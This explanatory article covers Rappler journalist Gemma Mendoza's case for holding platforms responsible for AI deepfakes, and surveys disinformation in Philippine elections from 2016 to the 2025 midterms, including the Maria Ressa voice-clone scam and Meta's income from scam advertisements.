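# Gemma Mendoza on generative AI, deepfakes and disinformation in Philippine elections

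## Gemma Mendoza's work and the background to Philippine election disinformation

Gemma Mendoza is a Filipino journalist who heads digital services at Rappler, an online news organisation in Manila, and leads its research on disinformation and platforms. She has studied political propaganda on Facebook since around the 2016 election, and in recent years has also spoken publicly about what artificial intelligence adds to it. Her main demands are that platforms label AI-made content and do not earn money from it. The midterm elections of 12 May 2025 were the first national vote in the Philippines since convincing fake video and speech became cheap to make, so they are a fair test of how much those demands matter.

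Mendoza earned a history degree from the University of the Philippines in 1994 and worked at the Senate for five years before turning to reporting in 2000, according to Rappler's *About Gemma B. Mendoza*. She joined the investigative magazine Newsbreak as a researcher and writer in January 2001, and as its online editor in 2006 she helped move it from print to the web. When the television network ABS-CBN partnered with Newsbreak in 2008, she became a deputy editor there and later editor-in-chief of the network's news site, ABS-CBNNews.com. She then joined Rappler's founding team and launched its Facebook page, Move.PH, in 2011.

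Much of Mendoza's job is building digital tools. In *Confronting journalism's Oppenheimer moment*, Mendoza (2025) describes working with Rappler's programmers on the results pages it has run every election year since 2013 and on Rai, a chatbot that draws on Rappler's own reporting. Her newsroom therefore uses technology from the AI companies she criticises.

### Philippine politics from 2016 to 2025

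Rodrigo Duterte, the mayor of Davao City, won the presidency in 2016 and began a war on drugs that killed thousands of people. Filipinos elect their vice-president separately, and that year Ferdinand "Bongbong" Marcos Jr. narrowly lost the vice-presidency to Leni Robredo, a liberal. Marcos is the son of the dictator Ferdinand Marcos Sr., who ruled for two decades until a popular uprising drove the family into exile in 1986. In 2022 Marcos Jr. beat Robredo for the presidency with more than half the vote. His running mate, Duterte's daughter Sara, became vice-president.

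The alliance did not last. *Influence Campaigns in the Philippines*, by the journalist Regine Cabato for the Influence Industry Project, traces the quarrel from a falling-out among the two families' online influencers to a livestream in which Sara Duterte threatened to have the president assassinated. By then the House of Representatives was investigating millions of pesos in irregular receipts from her office. The House impeached her in early February 2025. In March the Marcos government arrested her father and sent him to the International Criminal Court to face charges of crimes against humanity, and his supporters called this a kidnapping.

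Two months later voters filled 12 of the 24 seats in the Senate, the whole House, and provincial, city and town offices across the country. Cabato counts five Senate seats for Marcos's slate, five for Duterte's and two for the liberal opposition. The Senate race mattered more than in most midterms because senators try impeachment cases, and a conviction would have barred Sara Duterte from running for president in 2028. Both camps therefore had a strong motive to use disinformation, and both had inherited the means to spread it.

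### Disinformation before generative AI

Those means depended on Facebook. The Inquirer's *Troll armies wage 'history war' to push Marcos comeback* reported that about 67 million Filipinos, two-thirds of the population, had accounts before the 2019 election. VICE noted that people could use Facebook for free even without mobile data. Someone with no data credit could read a rumour on Facebook but would have to pay to read a newspaper's correction on its own website.

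A paid disinformation trade grew up around that audience. In *Architects of Networked Disinformation*, the media scholars Jonathan Corpus Ong and Jason Cabañes describe a hierarchy with advertising and public relations strategists working for politicians at the top, influencers below them and the operators of fake accounts at the bottom. In *Chasing the Wind*, Lanuza, Sanchez and Berizo (2026) describe a shift in hiring from mega-influencers in 2016 to influencers with much smaller followings in 2019, and then to what they call knowledge influencers in 2022, alongside operations that blurred the line between true and false.

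Arugay and Mendoza (2024), in *Digital Autocratisation and Electoral Disinformation in the Philippines*, cite an estimate that candidates spent between 600 million and 1.5 billion pesos (roughly $11 million to $27 million) on political influencers in the 2022 campaign. (This Mendoza is the political scientist Maria Elize Mendoza, not Gemma Mendoza.) They describe two main lines of propaganda. Duterte's camp justified the drug war and cast critics as communist sympathisers, a practice Filipinos call red-tagging. The Marcos camp portrayed the Marcos dictatorship as a golden age.

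Gemma Mendoza's best-documented research examines suspicious Facebook accounts, the lowest level of this trade. In the autumn of 2016 an investment analyst sent Rappler a list of 26 accounts he found suspicious. *How investigating a set of Facebook accounts revealed a coordinated effort*, which Mendoza wrote with Tantuco under her fuller surname, Bagayaua-Mendoza, explains how the newsroom checked them. The team entered each account's personal details, groups and other activity into spreadsheets and reviewed them by hand. One "Mutya Bautista" claimed to be a software analyst at ABS-CBN, but ABS-CBN said she did not work there. A reverse image search matched her photo to a Korean pop singer. She had 17 friends, very few in a country where people use Facebook to keep up with relatives abroad, yet she belonged to more than a hundred groups with a combined 2.3 million members. Each of the 26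 accounts had fewer than 50 friends, and they appeared to date from the last months of 2015, just before the presidential campaign.

Identical posts revealed that the accounts were connected. Bautista and another account shared the same false story about Robredo's past with two pro-Marcos groups on the same day, using identical captions, including the punctuation. This is coordinated inauthentic behaviour, in which accounts work together while hiding who runs them, so that a message looks more popular than it is.

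The accounts also promoted the same handful of websites. Several of those sites shared one Google AdSense number, which Google uses to identify whose account to credit for the advertisements on a page. The registrant's name in an old domain record for one site also appeared on one of the 26 accounts. The reporters called this man only the potential puppet master, which seems right on that evidence. Advertising was already part of the evidence years before Mendoza began to argue that platforms profit from deepfakes.

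Several independent checks provide strong evidence that the accounts were fake, but how much they achieved is far less certain. Group memberships overlap and most members never see a given post, so 2.3 million is the upper limit of the audience, not the number of people persuaded. The Government of Canada's *From 'likes' to leaders* says the 26 accounts influenced up to three million users, which treats exposure as influence. It also places them in a network built to elect Duterte, whereas Tantuco and Bagayaua-Mendoza found them working mainly for Marcos. Both can be true, because one of the websites the accounts promoted carried hoaxes in favour of both men.

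The investigation led Rappler to build Sharktank, a database that automatically collected posts from public Facebook pages and groups. By August 2019 it covered roughly 40,000 pages. Rappler used it that year for a three-part series, *Networked Propaganda*, which counted more than 360 pages and 280 groups supporting the Marcos family. New pages had begun to multiply in 2014, around the time Imelda Marcos, the dictator's widow, first said she wanted her son to be president. The pages systematically shared one another's posts, and Facebook had removed some of the pages for spam or coordinated inauthentic behaviour.

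The second part of the series includes a May 2014 post from a page called Pinoy Rap Radio, which said nobody had ever proved the Marcoses stole anything. The Supreme Court had ordered the forfeiture of Marcos assets in 2003. The post made its claim in writing, without faked images or audio, and had more than 331,000 shares by the time Rappler fact-checked it in November 2018. The page then deleted it without a correction.

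Rappler concluded that the strategy seemed to be working, citing Marcos's near-win in 2016. This is weak evidence, because a famous surname and an established political career would also explain a close race. Ong and Cabañes similarly caution that Duterte's online following reflected real discontent as well as paid work. The series provides much better evidence of how the network operated than of how many votes it changed.

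Some of these methods no longer work. The reporters had used Facebook's Graph Search to find users' posts in public groups, but Facebook closed that function in 2019. Its parent company, Meta, later shut down CrowdTangle, which researchers relied on to track how posts spread. Cabato adds that cuts in American funding have hurt Philippine research on disinformation, and she thinks the propagandists noticed. In 2019 a troll-farm worker had told her that platforms were catching fake accounts, so staff disguised them with non-political posts and wrote each message individually. By 2025 she saw a return to crude copying. *Rewriting reality* (2025), from the Philippine Center for Investigative Journalism (PCIJ), reports that the news site PressOne.PH tracked more than 200 accounts, many with Chinese names, that smeared Marcos between late 2024 and mid-2025.

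### Terms for AI-made and other fakes

Generative AI, software that produces text, images, sound or video on request, gave this trade new material and brought a vocabulary with it.

- A deepfake is audio, video or an image that someone has made or altered with AI so that a person seems to say or do what they did not. Fortune (2025) mentions a video from 2024 that appeared to show President Marcos taking illegal drugs.
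- Voice cloning generates speech that imitates a particular person's voice from recordings of it. Zagrusvon (2025), in *Voice-Cloning as Crisis Threat*, examines a fabricated Marcos recording that circulated in April 2024 over images of the South China Sea.
- A cheapfake, or shallowfake, needs no AI: someone cuts, splices, captions or mislabels real material. After Duterte's arrest, posts passed off photographs of protests abroad as rallies for him.
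- AI slop is cheap AI-generated content that people post in large volume, usually for attention or advertising income. Cabato's examples from TikTok include pictures of Duterte monuments that do not exist.

These overlap with one another and with the older methods. A cloned voice, for example, is one kind of deepfake. The drug video was a new sort of fake, but it spread through accounts that researchers traced to China and through pro-Duterte influencers, a route Mendoza's team would have recognised in 2016.

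### Mendoza's statements on AI, 2023 to 2025

Her public remarks on AI are scattered and mostly short, and many are recorded only in other people's reports. At a forum for student journalists in Lipa, south of Manila, in July 2023, she was still talking mainly about the algorithms behind social media feeds. Rappler quoted her as saying that machine learning "knows you more than your mother does" and can tailor messages accordingly. Later that year she was one of Rappler's speakers at the demonstration day for OpenAI's *Democratic Inputs to AI* (2023), the grant programme that funded Rappler's public consultation on rules for AI.

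Her earliest known comment on a particular deepfake dates from February 2024, when she told VERA Files that a video of Rappler's chief executive promoting cryptocurrency was "definitely a deep fake" (*Maria Ressa NOT endorsing 'bitcoin platform'*, 2024).

On 1 May 2024, Mendoza spoke at a conference of investigative journalists about her own newsroom, Rappler. It had used GPT-3, an early OpenAI text model, to write almost 50,000 candidate profiles for the 2022 elections, and had restricted the model to data its staff had verified so that it would not invent things. PCIJ's *AI is here* (2024) quotes her as saying that whenever a newsroom produces something with AI, "it needs to be clear and the public needs to know". She was asking publishers, including Rappler, to disclose their use of AI a year and a half before the panel where she discussed technology companies' duty to label fakes.

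Mendoza addressed deepfakes directly at two events in autumn 2024. In September she told a government information summit that deepfakes cost less to make than the equipment and software needed to assess them. *State media lead way in combating fake news* (Adriano, 2024), a state news agency report, paraphrases her remark and gives no figures. On 19 November she warned young people in Iloilo City, in the central Philippines, that deepfake audio could sway opinion during the coming election. *Rappler Prepares Iloilo Youth Leaders for 2025 Polls* (Bautista), a local newspaper report, covers the warning in one sentence without quoting her. Investigators similarly told the Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN) that cloned voices could become a bigger threat to elections than fake video because they are easier and cheaper to produce.

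She also discussed deepfakes on an episode of the podcast AI-FLUENT. The undated episode notes list how people use the technology among the topics but do not include her comments on it.

She made her remarks about platforms, labels and profit at a panel in Manila on 24 November 2025. The source is Rappler's own news report, which the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC reposted as *24th Jaime V. Ongpin lecture focuses on fighting disinformation* (2025).

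Three weeks later she published the essay on journalism's "Oppenheimer moment", which is about the scraping of news sites. It is her latest known statement on AI and the only long one under her own name. Rappler had told AI companies' crawlers to keep out through its robots.txt file, which lists what automated visitors may not fetch. She writes that ChatGPT still supplied Rappler's reporting, sometimes through other sites that had copied it. She infers from the speed of one answer that ChatGPT already held the whole article. It may have, but it could have answered just as fast from a search index that had stored the page earlier, and she offers no test to distinguish the two. She adds that OpenAI has paid a handful of publishers for their content, none of them from the Global South, and that Rappler asked and got nothing. The essay doesn't mention deepfakes, so the November panel remains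 the main source for her case against the platforms that carry them.

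## Mendoza's case for holding platforms responsible for deepfakes

According to the Rappler report on MEXC, Mendoza said at the November 2025 panel, part of the yearly Jaime V. Ongpin lecture at the Ateneo Professional Schools, that synthetic material and AI slop, especially hyperrealistic deepfake video, had drowned out real content in people's feeds. She argued that technology companies should be responsible for labelling it. She also said that platforms make money as deepfakes spread, citing a Reuters investigation of Meta from earlier that month.

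Nearly all of this is the reporter's paraphrase, and Mendoza may not have presented the claims as one argument, but they fit together well. A platform ranks the feed, takes the advertiser's money and keeps the records of who posted and who paid. Neither viewers nor the person shown in a deepfake can do any of this. If the platform also earns money while a deepfake circulates, it has a reason to delay removing it. So the platform should have the duty to act, and someone outside the company has to enforce it.

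Mendoza's claim about crowding out is plausible, but outsiders can't test it well. A large number of AI posts isn't enough to support it, because posts that no one sees displace nothing. The claim depends on how much viewing time AI material takes up and whether people would otherwise have watched something real. Rappler's account has no figure for either. The platforms could supply one, but Jamael Jacob, the lawyer who directs Ateneo's data protection office, told the same audience that big technology companies often resist calls for transparency by treating their algorithms as trade secrets.

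Labelling deepfakes works only if platforms can recognise them even when their makers try to evade detection. In early 2024 Meta promised to label images if it detected the industry's standard markers of AI origin. In Rappler's *Russian scam network circulates Maria Ressa deepfake through Facebook, Microsoft’s Bing* (2024), a Microsoft spokesperson said such markers are weak because software for removing watermarks already exists and anyone who runs an open-source generator can delete the code that adds them. Meta may therefore label a hobbyist's AI picture but miss a criminal's. Viewers also have to notice the label and believe it. Dominic Ligot, an AI ethics specialist on the same panel, preferred to limit the reach of bad actors who coordinate to spread falsehoods.

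For the claim about profit to hold, fakes must bring in money, and that money must affect how the company polices them. Any business that sells billions of advertisements will take some money from criminals by accident, but it deserves much more blame if it leaves their advertisements up for the revenue.

Mendoza's only direct quotation in the report is about content theft rather than deepfakes. She said that "platforms should not be allowed to profit from content theft", and that this theft would eventually kill the market of information, art and culture that AI draws on. Her "Oppenheimer moment" essay makes the same complaint and adds that publishers who tailored their pages to Google and Facebook at least got readers in return, whereas chatbots send back very little traffic. Content theft and deepfakes are separate wrongs, since a chatbot can summarize a news story accurately and still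 leave the publisher unpaid, and a deepfake deceives its audience even if its maker owns all the footage. A rule against one would not necessarily cover the other. The fake that Mendoza's newsroom dealt with in 2024 involved both.

### The Maria Ressa deepfake

In November 2022 Maria Ressa, Rappler's chief executive and a Nobel Peace Prize laureate, went on Stephen Colbert's American talk show to discuss her book *How to Stand Up to a Dictator*. Someone later added an AI clone of her voice to the footage, so that she appeared to say she was earning money from Bitcoin. According to Rappler, her lips matched the words most of the time, but there were enough mismatches to show that the video was fake.

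A new Facebook page called Method Business posted it. After 21 hours the video had 22,000 views.

The fakers also built a website around the video. VERA Files found that the site copied the designs of Rappler and CNN Philippines, switching between them whenever a visitor reloaded the page. CNN Philippines had shut down on 31 January 2024, but the fake article was dated 5 February. It described Ressa helping Colbert open an account and promised at least 120,000 pesos a month (about $2,100) on an investment of 14,500 pesos (about $260). Clicking on the comments led to a form that asked for personal details to sign up for a scheme called Bitcoin Method.

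An advertisement on Microsoft's Bing sent people to the site. Its text, "The end for her?", hinted at a scandal and did not mention Bitcoin. The site's headline claimed that Ressa could be sued for remarks on live television, and the article added that banks had demanded a halt to the broadcast. The pages opened only for people using Philippine internet providers, so investigators abroad needed workarounds to see them.

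People began alerting Rappler on 6 February. Mendoza told VERA Files that her team was investigating and had asked the platforms for "help in rooting out the actors behind this". Meta removed the video under its rules on fraud and deception but left the Method Business page up. Microsoft took down the advertisement, but within days a new advertisement for the same content appeared on Bing, with the content now hosted on a newly registered domain. Microsoft told Rappler that it had closed 520,000 accounts for fraudulent or misleading activity since April 2023, and conceded that it needed to do more.

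An AI label would have done little here. Fraud violates the platforms' rules whether or not it involves AI, so the right response was to remove the content. Mendoza was asking for help in finding the culprits. Meta had also prohibited deepfakes since 2020, although its Oversight Board had just called the rules incoherent. The case supports her demand that platforms be held responsible for the content they carry much more strongly than it supports her demand for labels.

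### How Qurium traced the fake

Rappler investigated the site with Qurium, a Swedish digital forensics group. Qurium's *Deep fake of Maria Ressa connected to Russian cyberscam network* cites domain records showing that the address was registered on 10 January 2024. A cached copy from 25 January advertised a "Handy Heater" in the name of TD Globus Contract, a Russian company that had been inactive since 2019. Qurium thinks the operators exposed this page by mistake while preparing the fake.

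Qurium used the mistake to look for other sites linked to the same company. It reports finding more than 40, all with code that forwarded visitors' names and phone numbers to M1, a Russian advertising broker. The published list has 45 lines, but 22 are repeats. The remaining 23 sites, including the Ressa one, are still enough to establish a pattern.

In this scheme, M1 pays website owners for the contact details they collect and passes the details to the sellers. Usually a call centre then rings the victim, who pays cash at the post office for a parcel of junk or a bag of sawdust. The site owner can claim to know nothing about the goods, and M1 can say that it does not monitor what people promote.

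Two further clues pointed to Russia. The images on the fake news pages had Cyrillic text in their metadata (the hidden information that software stores in a file), and their timestamps used Moscow's time zone. Qurium rightly calls these solid indications but not conclusive proof, since metadata is easy to alter, and Istanbul and Nairobi keep the same time as Moscow. The heater page and the M1 code are stronger evidence, but they identify the infrastructure and not the person who used it. M1 pays outside affiliates, and another advertising network publishes a guide to promoting its products, so the faker could have been a customer from almost anywhere. Qurium goes too far in concluding that Russians made the video, and nothing in its evidence implicates the Russian state.

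Rappler and Qurium also disagree on the video's date. Rappler says it was on Facebook on 25 January. Qurium's timeline has 5 February, while its introduction and its press release, *A lie told a million times becomes a fact* (2024), have 6 February. February looks more likely, because Qurium dates the Facebook page to 24 January and a caption in Rappler's story has the page as weeks old when it posted the video, although the main text has a few days. VERA Files dates the fake article to 26 January from the article's source code, but Qurium's timeline links that date to a real Rappler article that the fakers had copied.

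The campaign's end date is also uncertain. Rappler says the campaign ran from 28 November 2023 to 25 February 2024, whereas Qurium says the preparations lasted from 28 November to 5 February. Rappler may have counted later activity, such as the second advertisement, or one of the dates may be a mistake.

### From a scam to an election

Qurium believes that the fakers wanted to discredit Ressa as well as make money, and the wording of the Bing advertisement gives this some support. But a scandal about a famous person also attracts clicks, and these clicks led to a form that collected people's details. Rappler also found a similar deepfake of a Filipino businessman that seemed to be spreading in the same way, which fits a fraud business better than a grudge against one journalist. The video harmed Ressa whatever the motive. Cheryll Soriano, a communications professor at De La Salle University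 and one of those who spotted the video, told Rappler that even a failed scam would damage Ressa's reputation and the credibility of news organisations.

The case is good evidence of what was technically possible fifteen months before the midterms. Anonymous people could clone a well-known voice, copy a newsroom's pages, buy an advertisement and show all of it only to Filipinos. Qurium thinks they probably restricted the audience with Keitaro, an off-the-shelf advertising tracker. Such a restriction would be very useful in a campaign because it hides a fake from researchers abroad and perhaps from a platform's foreign reviewers. Even a quick takedown might come too late in the last days before a vote.

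It is unclear whether such a fake would change many votes. The video was played 22,000 times, but neither Rappler nor Qurium reports how many people believed it or lost money. A scam can also succeed with a response rate too low to help a politician. If one viewer in a thousand hands over a phone number, the scammers have 22 leads to sell, but 22 votes would make no difference in a Senate race. Deepfakes of actual candidates are much better evidence of whether fakes change votes.

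### Meta's income from fraudulent advertisements

The investigation Mendoza cited draws on internal Meta documents from 2021 to 2025. Jeff Horwitz published it at Reuters on 6 November 2025, and the Pulitzer Prizes' page *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* lists it among the winning entries. Late in 2024, Meta projected that about 10% of that year's revenue, or $16 billion, would come from advertisements for scams and banned goods, including illegal casinos and prohibited medical products. A narrower estimate put the income from advertisements with clear signs of fraud at about $7 billion a year, and Meta believed it showed users 15 billion of these a day.

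Horwitz gives no separate figure for deepfakes. The nearest category is advertising that carries a higher legal risk, such as ads that falsely claim to come from a brand or public figure, which one document valued at $3.5 billion every six months. Mendoza therefore has good evidence for saying that Meta earns a great deal from fraud, but how much of that fraud involves AI is unknown. The figures are also worldwide and concern consumer scams, not political propaganda. They do not cover the advertisement in the Ressa case, which Microsoft sold.

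The second part of her claim, that the money affects enforcement, has stronger support. Meta banned an advertiser only when its systems rated fraud at least 95% certain. Businesses bid against one another for space on Facebook and Instagram, and under a policy of "penalty bids", suspected scammers below that threshold had to pay more to win.

According to Rappler's report, Mendoza described this as charging suspected fraudsters more for amplification instead of investigating them. That is a little unfair to Meta. The higher price was meant to make scammers lose auctions, and Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said tests showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower advertising revenue overall. But Meta kept selling space to people it thought were probably criminals, and it earned more from each advertisement they placed.

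Other documents show that in the first half of 2025, the team vetting suspicious advertisers was not supposed to take any action that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of revenue, or about $135 million. Some big spenders could collect over 500 strikes before Meta shut them down. According to a November 2024 document, income from the legally riskier scam advertisements almost certainly exceeded the cost of any settlement with regulators. Stone replied that the 0.15% figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit, and he denied that Meta acts only when regulators force it to.

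He also said the documents gave a selective and distorted picture. He called the 10% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive", saying it counted many legitimate advertisements, but declined to give a corrected number. He said user reports of scam advertisements had fallen by 58% in 18 months and that Meta had removed more than 134 million pieces of scam advertising so far in 2025. The fall in reports is encouraging but doesn't prove that scams declined, since people may stop reporting them if nothing happens. In 2023 Meta's own staff estimated that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of valid reports about scam messages.

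Three weeks after the lecture, Horwitz and his colleague Engen Tham published a report that came closer to testing Mendoza's argument. It also appears on the Pulitzer Prizes page. Meta had calculated that 19% of its advertising revenue from China came from scams, illegal gambling, pornography and other banned content. A special team cut the share to 9% in the second half of 2024. Meta then disbanded the team, and by the middle of 2025 the share was back to about 16%. Stone said that the team was always temporary and that chief executive Mark Zuckerberg had told staff to redouble their efforts everywhere. That may be true, but it doesn't explain why Meta gave up a method that was working. The episode suggests that a platform can halve such advertising when it tries, but may not keep trying if the cost is high.

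Sandeep Abraham, a former Meta safety investigator, argued that regulators would not let a bank profit from fraud, so they should not let a technology company do it. He was quoted in *Internal documents show Meta is earning a fortune*, the Gulf Times version of the first story. His argument is close to Mendoza's position and easier to turn into a rule. Banks have to check who their customers are, and a similar duty on platforms would cover both AI-made and ordinary scams, without anyone first having to work out whether a video was a deepfake.

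### Rai and the use of AI in newsrooms

Rai, the chatbot that Mendoza helped to build, began in 2023 as the moderator of Rappler's OpenAI-funded consultation. Since October 2024 it has answered questions in Rappler's app using more than 400,000 published stories and data on the last five national and local elections. In GIJN's *How Newsrooms Are Using AI Chatbots to Leverage Their Own Reporting*, Mendoza objects that AI in general takes information from everywhere and "basically treats each point as if it's the same". Rai therefore uses only material that Rappler has checked.

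It does this with a knowledge graph, a database of politicians, parties, offices and places and the links between them. When a reader asks a question, the software looks up the relevant facts and stories and gives them to a language model, which writes the answer. Her colleague Don Kevin Hapal, Rappler's head of data and innovation, told DW Akademie in *Advancing dialogue with the help of AI* that this technique, called GraphRAG, is used to avoid hallucinations. Hapal also said that the app's AI flags abusive comments around the clock, while a human moderator decides what to do about them.

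Mendoza told GIJN that chatbots tend to answer even when they lack checked information, so Rai must be able to reply that it has no answer. She warned other newsrooms not to leave the design solely to engineers. Rappler's own reporters also use Rai. Its faith reporter gets help with background pieces, and others catch up on long-running hearings, such as those on the Duterte confidential funds. Rai is supposed to take in new stories every 15 minutes, but for several weeks one July a fault kept out the latest ones, leaving some answers out of date. Latanya Sweeney of the Harvard Kennedy School cautioned that chatbots of this kind may give a skewed picture of one part of government if their archive is full of controversies about it, even if every story is accurate.

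Rai is a reasonable model for what AI companies could do with their own chatbots, but a much weaker one for Facebook, where strangers write the posts and nobody checks them first. It also can't do much about a deepfake in someone's feed, because the viewer would have to become suspicious, open Rappler's app and ask about it.

Rappler also has interests in this dispute. Mendoza told GIJN that a central purpose of Rai was to get people to use the app, because social media companies now give news much less prominence. In February 2026 Rappler won a place in an AI programme that Google supports, according to MEXC's *Rappler among 12 global publishers awarded AI innovation grant* (2026). It therefore competes with the platforms for readers while relying on them for some of its funding. The Meta documents are equally damaging whoever cites them, but Rappler would benefit directly from a ban on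 profiting from "content theft", so the case for that ban should not rest on a publisher's word.

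## How much generative AI changed the 2025 midterm elections

People who followed the 2025 midterms disagree about whether AI fakes have become a large part of campaigning. Mendoza's demands matter most for Philippine elections if they have. Paco Pangalangan, a consultant on disinformation and technology policy, argued in the South China Morning Post's *Disinformation and AI-generated content drive growing partisan divide* that low digital literacy, eroding trust in institutions, and platforms that reward engagement over accuracy had created a "perfect storm" for false stories, particularly AI-made ones.

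Others think older methods still account for most election disinformation. In *Future-Proofing Elections Against Deepfake Disinformation*, Van Damme (2025) reviewed the elections of 2024 and 2025 worldwide for the civil society alliance CIVICUS and concluded that the feared "deepfake election" never arrived. Across the Global South, cheapfakes and coordinated fake accounts remained more common than deepfakes. However, the Philippines is not among the review's four case studies. Van Damme also warns that videos made with OpenAI's Sora, released in autumn 2025, lack the flaws that gave many earlier fakes away. The 2025 campaign may therefore be a poor guide to the 2028 election.

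Mendoza warned about deepfake audio before the vote and complained six months after it that synthetic material had drowned out real content. These statements are closer to Pangalangan's view but do not quite commit her to it. She is not known to have compared deepfakes with cheapfakes or claimed that AI changed the 2025 result.

### Four fakes of politicians

In April 2024, a year before the midterms, a YouTube channel called Dapat Balita posted a slideshow of Chinese and Philippine vessels with a clone of President Marcos's voice. According to Maitem's *‘Audio deepfake’ of Marcos Jnr ordering military action against China*, the fake Marcos said he could no longer allow Filipinos to get hurt by China's actions and had told soldiers to retaliate if necessary. He also called Duterte's alleged "gentleman's agreement" with Xi Jinping treason. The real Marcos had recently said that the idea of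 a secret deal with China horrified him, so the fake exaggerated a view he already held.

Zagrusvon used YouTube statistics from an outside source to date the upload to the 24 hours from 8 p.m. on 19 April. The presidential communications office denied the recording at 8:31 p.m. on 23 April, three to four days later, and the national news media reported it only after that. Acting on a citizen's tip, police found the channel and a Facebook page of the same name, with managers in the Philippines and Pakistan. The channel came down, but another with the same name reposted the video. More than two weeks after the denial, VERA Files' *Audio clip of Marcos calling Duterte’s ‘gentlemen’s agreement’ with China treason FAKE* (2024) covered a reel with the same audio. Officials suspected a foreign actor and then announced a "possible source", but Zagrusvon names no culprit.

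The denial exposed this fake because the president's office knew what orders he had given. A denial would work much less well for a supposed private remark, since politicians also deny real recordings. Zagrusvon found no sign that YouTube had put an AI label or warning on the video. This fits Mendoza's complaint about platforms, but the original page is gone and no archive saved it, so the video may have had a label.

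Filipinos call the video that appears to show Marcos taking drugs the "polvoron video", after a powdery sweet. *Two coordinated networks, one domestic, one foreign*, a 2026 investigation by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, traces the rumour behind it to Filipinos. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute found Spamouflage, a long-running pro-China network of fake accounts, posting the video on X and YouTube. According to PCIJ, it went viral around the time Marcos signed laws protecting the country's maritime zones. The timing suggests a motive for China but doesn't show who made the video. PCIJ says the video was debunked but doesn't explain how. Spamouflage accounts were still repeating the rumour in 2026.

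After Duterte's arrest in March 2025, a clip circulated in which his daughter Sara seemed to protest in fluent Mandarin. The news agency AFP exposed it by using reverse image and keyword searches to match the footage to a press briefing in The Hague, which an Indian channel had streamed on 16 March. She spoke no Mandarin there. AFP's findings appear in *Clip of Sara Duterte speaking up on father’s arrest in fluent Mandarin*, published by Tsek.ph, a coalition of Philippine newsrooms, universities and civil society groups that fact-checks election claims. Sara Duterte has spoken some Mandarin on camera before, which may have made the clip more believable. As in the Ressa deepfake, the faker put false speech over genuine footage. The faker's allegiance is hard to guess, because the clip could win her sympathy among Chinese speakers or make her look like Beijing's candidate.

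The fourth case is a series of attacks on Makabayan, a coalition of left-wing parties that opponents have long red-tagged. FactRakers, a group of student fact-checkers at the University of the Philippines, traced much of the material to Gabay, a Facebook page that began on 21 January 2025 and had made 44 short videos by mid-April. A second page, Katunayan TV, reposted Gabay's material on Facebook and TikTok. Tsek.ph published a summary of the findings. A deepfake from 11 March showed the Senate candidate France Castro and five colleagues dancing, twirling and boxing, and labelled them recruiters for the New People's Army, the communist rebels' armed wing. In an earlier video, fabricated audio made another Senate candidate, Teddy Casiño, and several party mates seem to admit that their party had fooled people for 20 years.

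The first video could hurt Castro even if viewers knew she hadn't really boxed on camera, because the damaging part was the word "recruiter". The makers could have typed that word under an ordinary photograph. They did something very similar in February, when they edited the signs in a real picture so that young candidates seemed to declare support for terrorists. Castro asked the Commission on Elections (Comelec), which runs Philippine elections, and the government's technology department to get the posts removed.

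### What the fact-checkers counted

Two days before the vote, *AI fakery rises, but cheapfakes still rule the race* (Gonzales and Chua, 2025) analysed the altered material that Tsek.ph's members had checked since the national campaign began on 11 February. It found 35 separate altered claims, of which 11 (31%) were likely deepfakes and 24 were cheapfakes. Ten of the deepfakes had manipulated audio and nine had manipulated video, so at least eight had both. Mendoza's warning about deepfake audio therefore looks sensible, although at most two of the deepfakes had manipulated audio alone.

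One deepfake put the first lady, Liza Araneta-Marcos, into a campaign video for Duterte's Senate candidates. Its makers animated a photograph she had posted of herself showing off a handbag in Rome. Another depicted a made-up feud between President Marcos and Elon Musk over a cryptocurrency platform, and a third showed the basketball player LeBron James appearing to comment on Duterte's case. Some of the eleven deepfakes used the faces of newsreaders and businessmen to promote scams rather than to win votes. One featured an invented AI presenter who endorsed the detained preacher Apollo Quiboloy for the Senate. Under a strict definition this video was not a deepfake, because it did not impersonate a real person.

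The cheapfakes could be just as inventive. Editors took a clip of the television host Vice Ganda endorsing one Senate candidate, Benhur Abalos, and altered it to make videos in which Vice Ganda appeared to endorse twelve of Abalos's rivals. AI would have added little to these videos. Gonzales and Chua count 14 cheapfakes that directly targeted campaigns, eight about Sara Duterte's impeachment, four that targeted news organisations, three about her father's arrest and three about the feud between the families. These add up to 32, so some of the 24 cheapfakes must belong to more than one group.

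The 31% is a share of the altered claims that fact-checkers chose to examine, which may be very different from what voters saw. Fact-checkers look for claims that are spreading, seem harmful and can be disproved. A deepfake of the president is newsworthy, so they are likely to check it, which would make the share too high. But they can easily miss a very convincing voice clone, or one that circulates only in private chats, which would make the share too low. Nobody knows which error is bigger. The count also excludes text-only lies, and a fake seen by a hundred people counts the same as one seen by a million. Gonzales and Chua give no audience figures for the eleven deepfakes.

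Their analysis can't show whether fakes changed votes, and they don't claim that it does. To find out, researchers would need to know who saw a fake, who believed it and how those people would otherwise have voted. Polls taken before and after are a poor substitute because so much else was happening. PCIJ, for example, writes that propaganda had "paid off" by the end of 2025, citing a survey that showed trust in Marcos falling and trust in Sara Duterte recovering. But a huge corruption scandal over flood control projects had broken in the meantime, and that alone could have greatly reduced public trust in Marcos.

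### What observers and field researchers found

The EU Election Observation Mission, which had more than 200 observers, concluded in its *Final Report* (2025) that disinformation had a "limited impact" on the campaign, although the people it interviewed had expected disinformation to dominate. It gave much of the credit to quick removals. Comelec asked Meta to take down 1,326 pieces of content, and Meta agreed to 94% of the requests within 24 hours. In the six days up to and including election day, TikTok removed 4,100 posts that broke its rules. The mission also noted that VERA Files and Rappler had reviewed only 57 election-related posts during the campaign.

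This evidence is weaker than it sounds. The number of posts that two newsrooms can review depends on their staff as well as on the amount of disinformation. Meta's 24 hours started when Comelec complained, not when the post went up, and Comelec can complain only about posts it notices. The mission's social media analyst, Lukasz Widla-Domaradzki, acknowledged this problem, telling Chi (2025) in *Disinformation had ‘limited impact’ on polls* that coordinated fake accounts were "very hard to find" and that the full picture was beyond the mission's scope. The mission was less convincing when it attributed the gap between its findings and media reports partly to a limited understanding of what disinformation is.

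The observers' report also doesn't assess deepfakes separately in its chapter on social media, and its conclusion is about the campaign, not votes. But if one deepfake had dominated the final weeks, the observers would probably have noticed. They found that 54 political advertisements worth about 9 million pesos ($160,000) kept running on Facebook during the second of two periods when the law bans campaigning, which suggests that Meta was slower to act on paid content than on Comelec's complaints.

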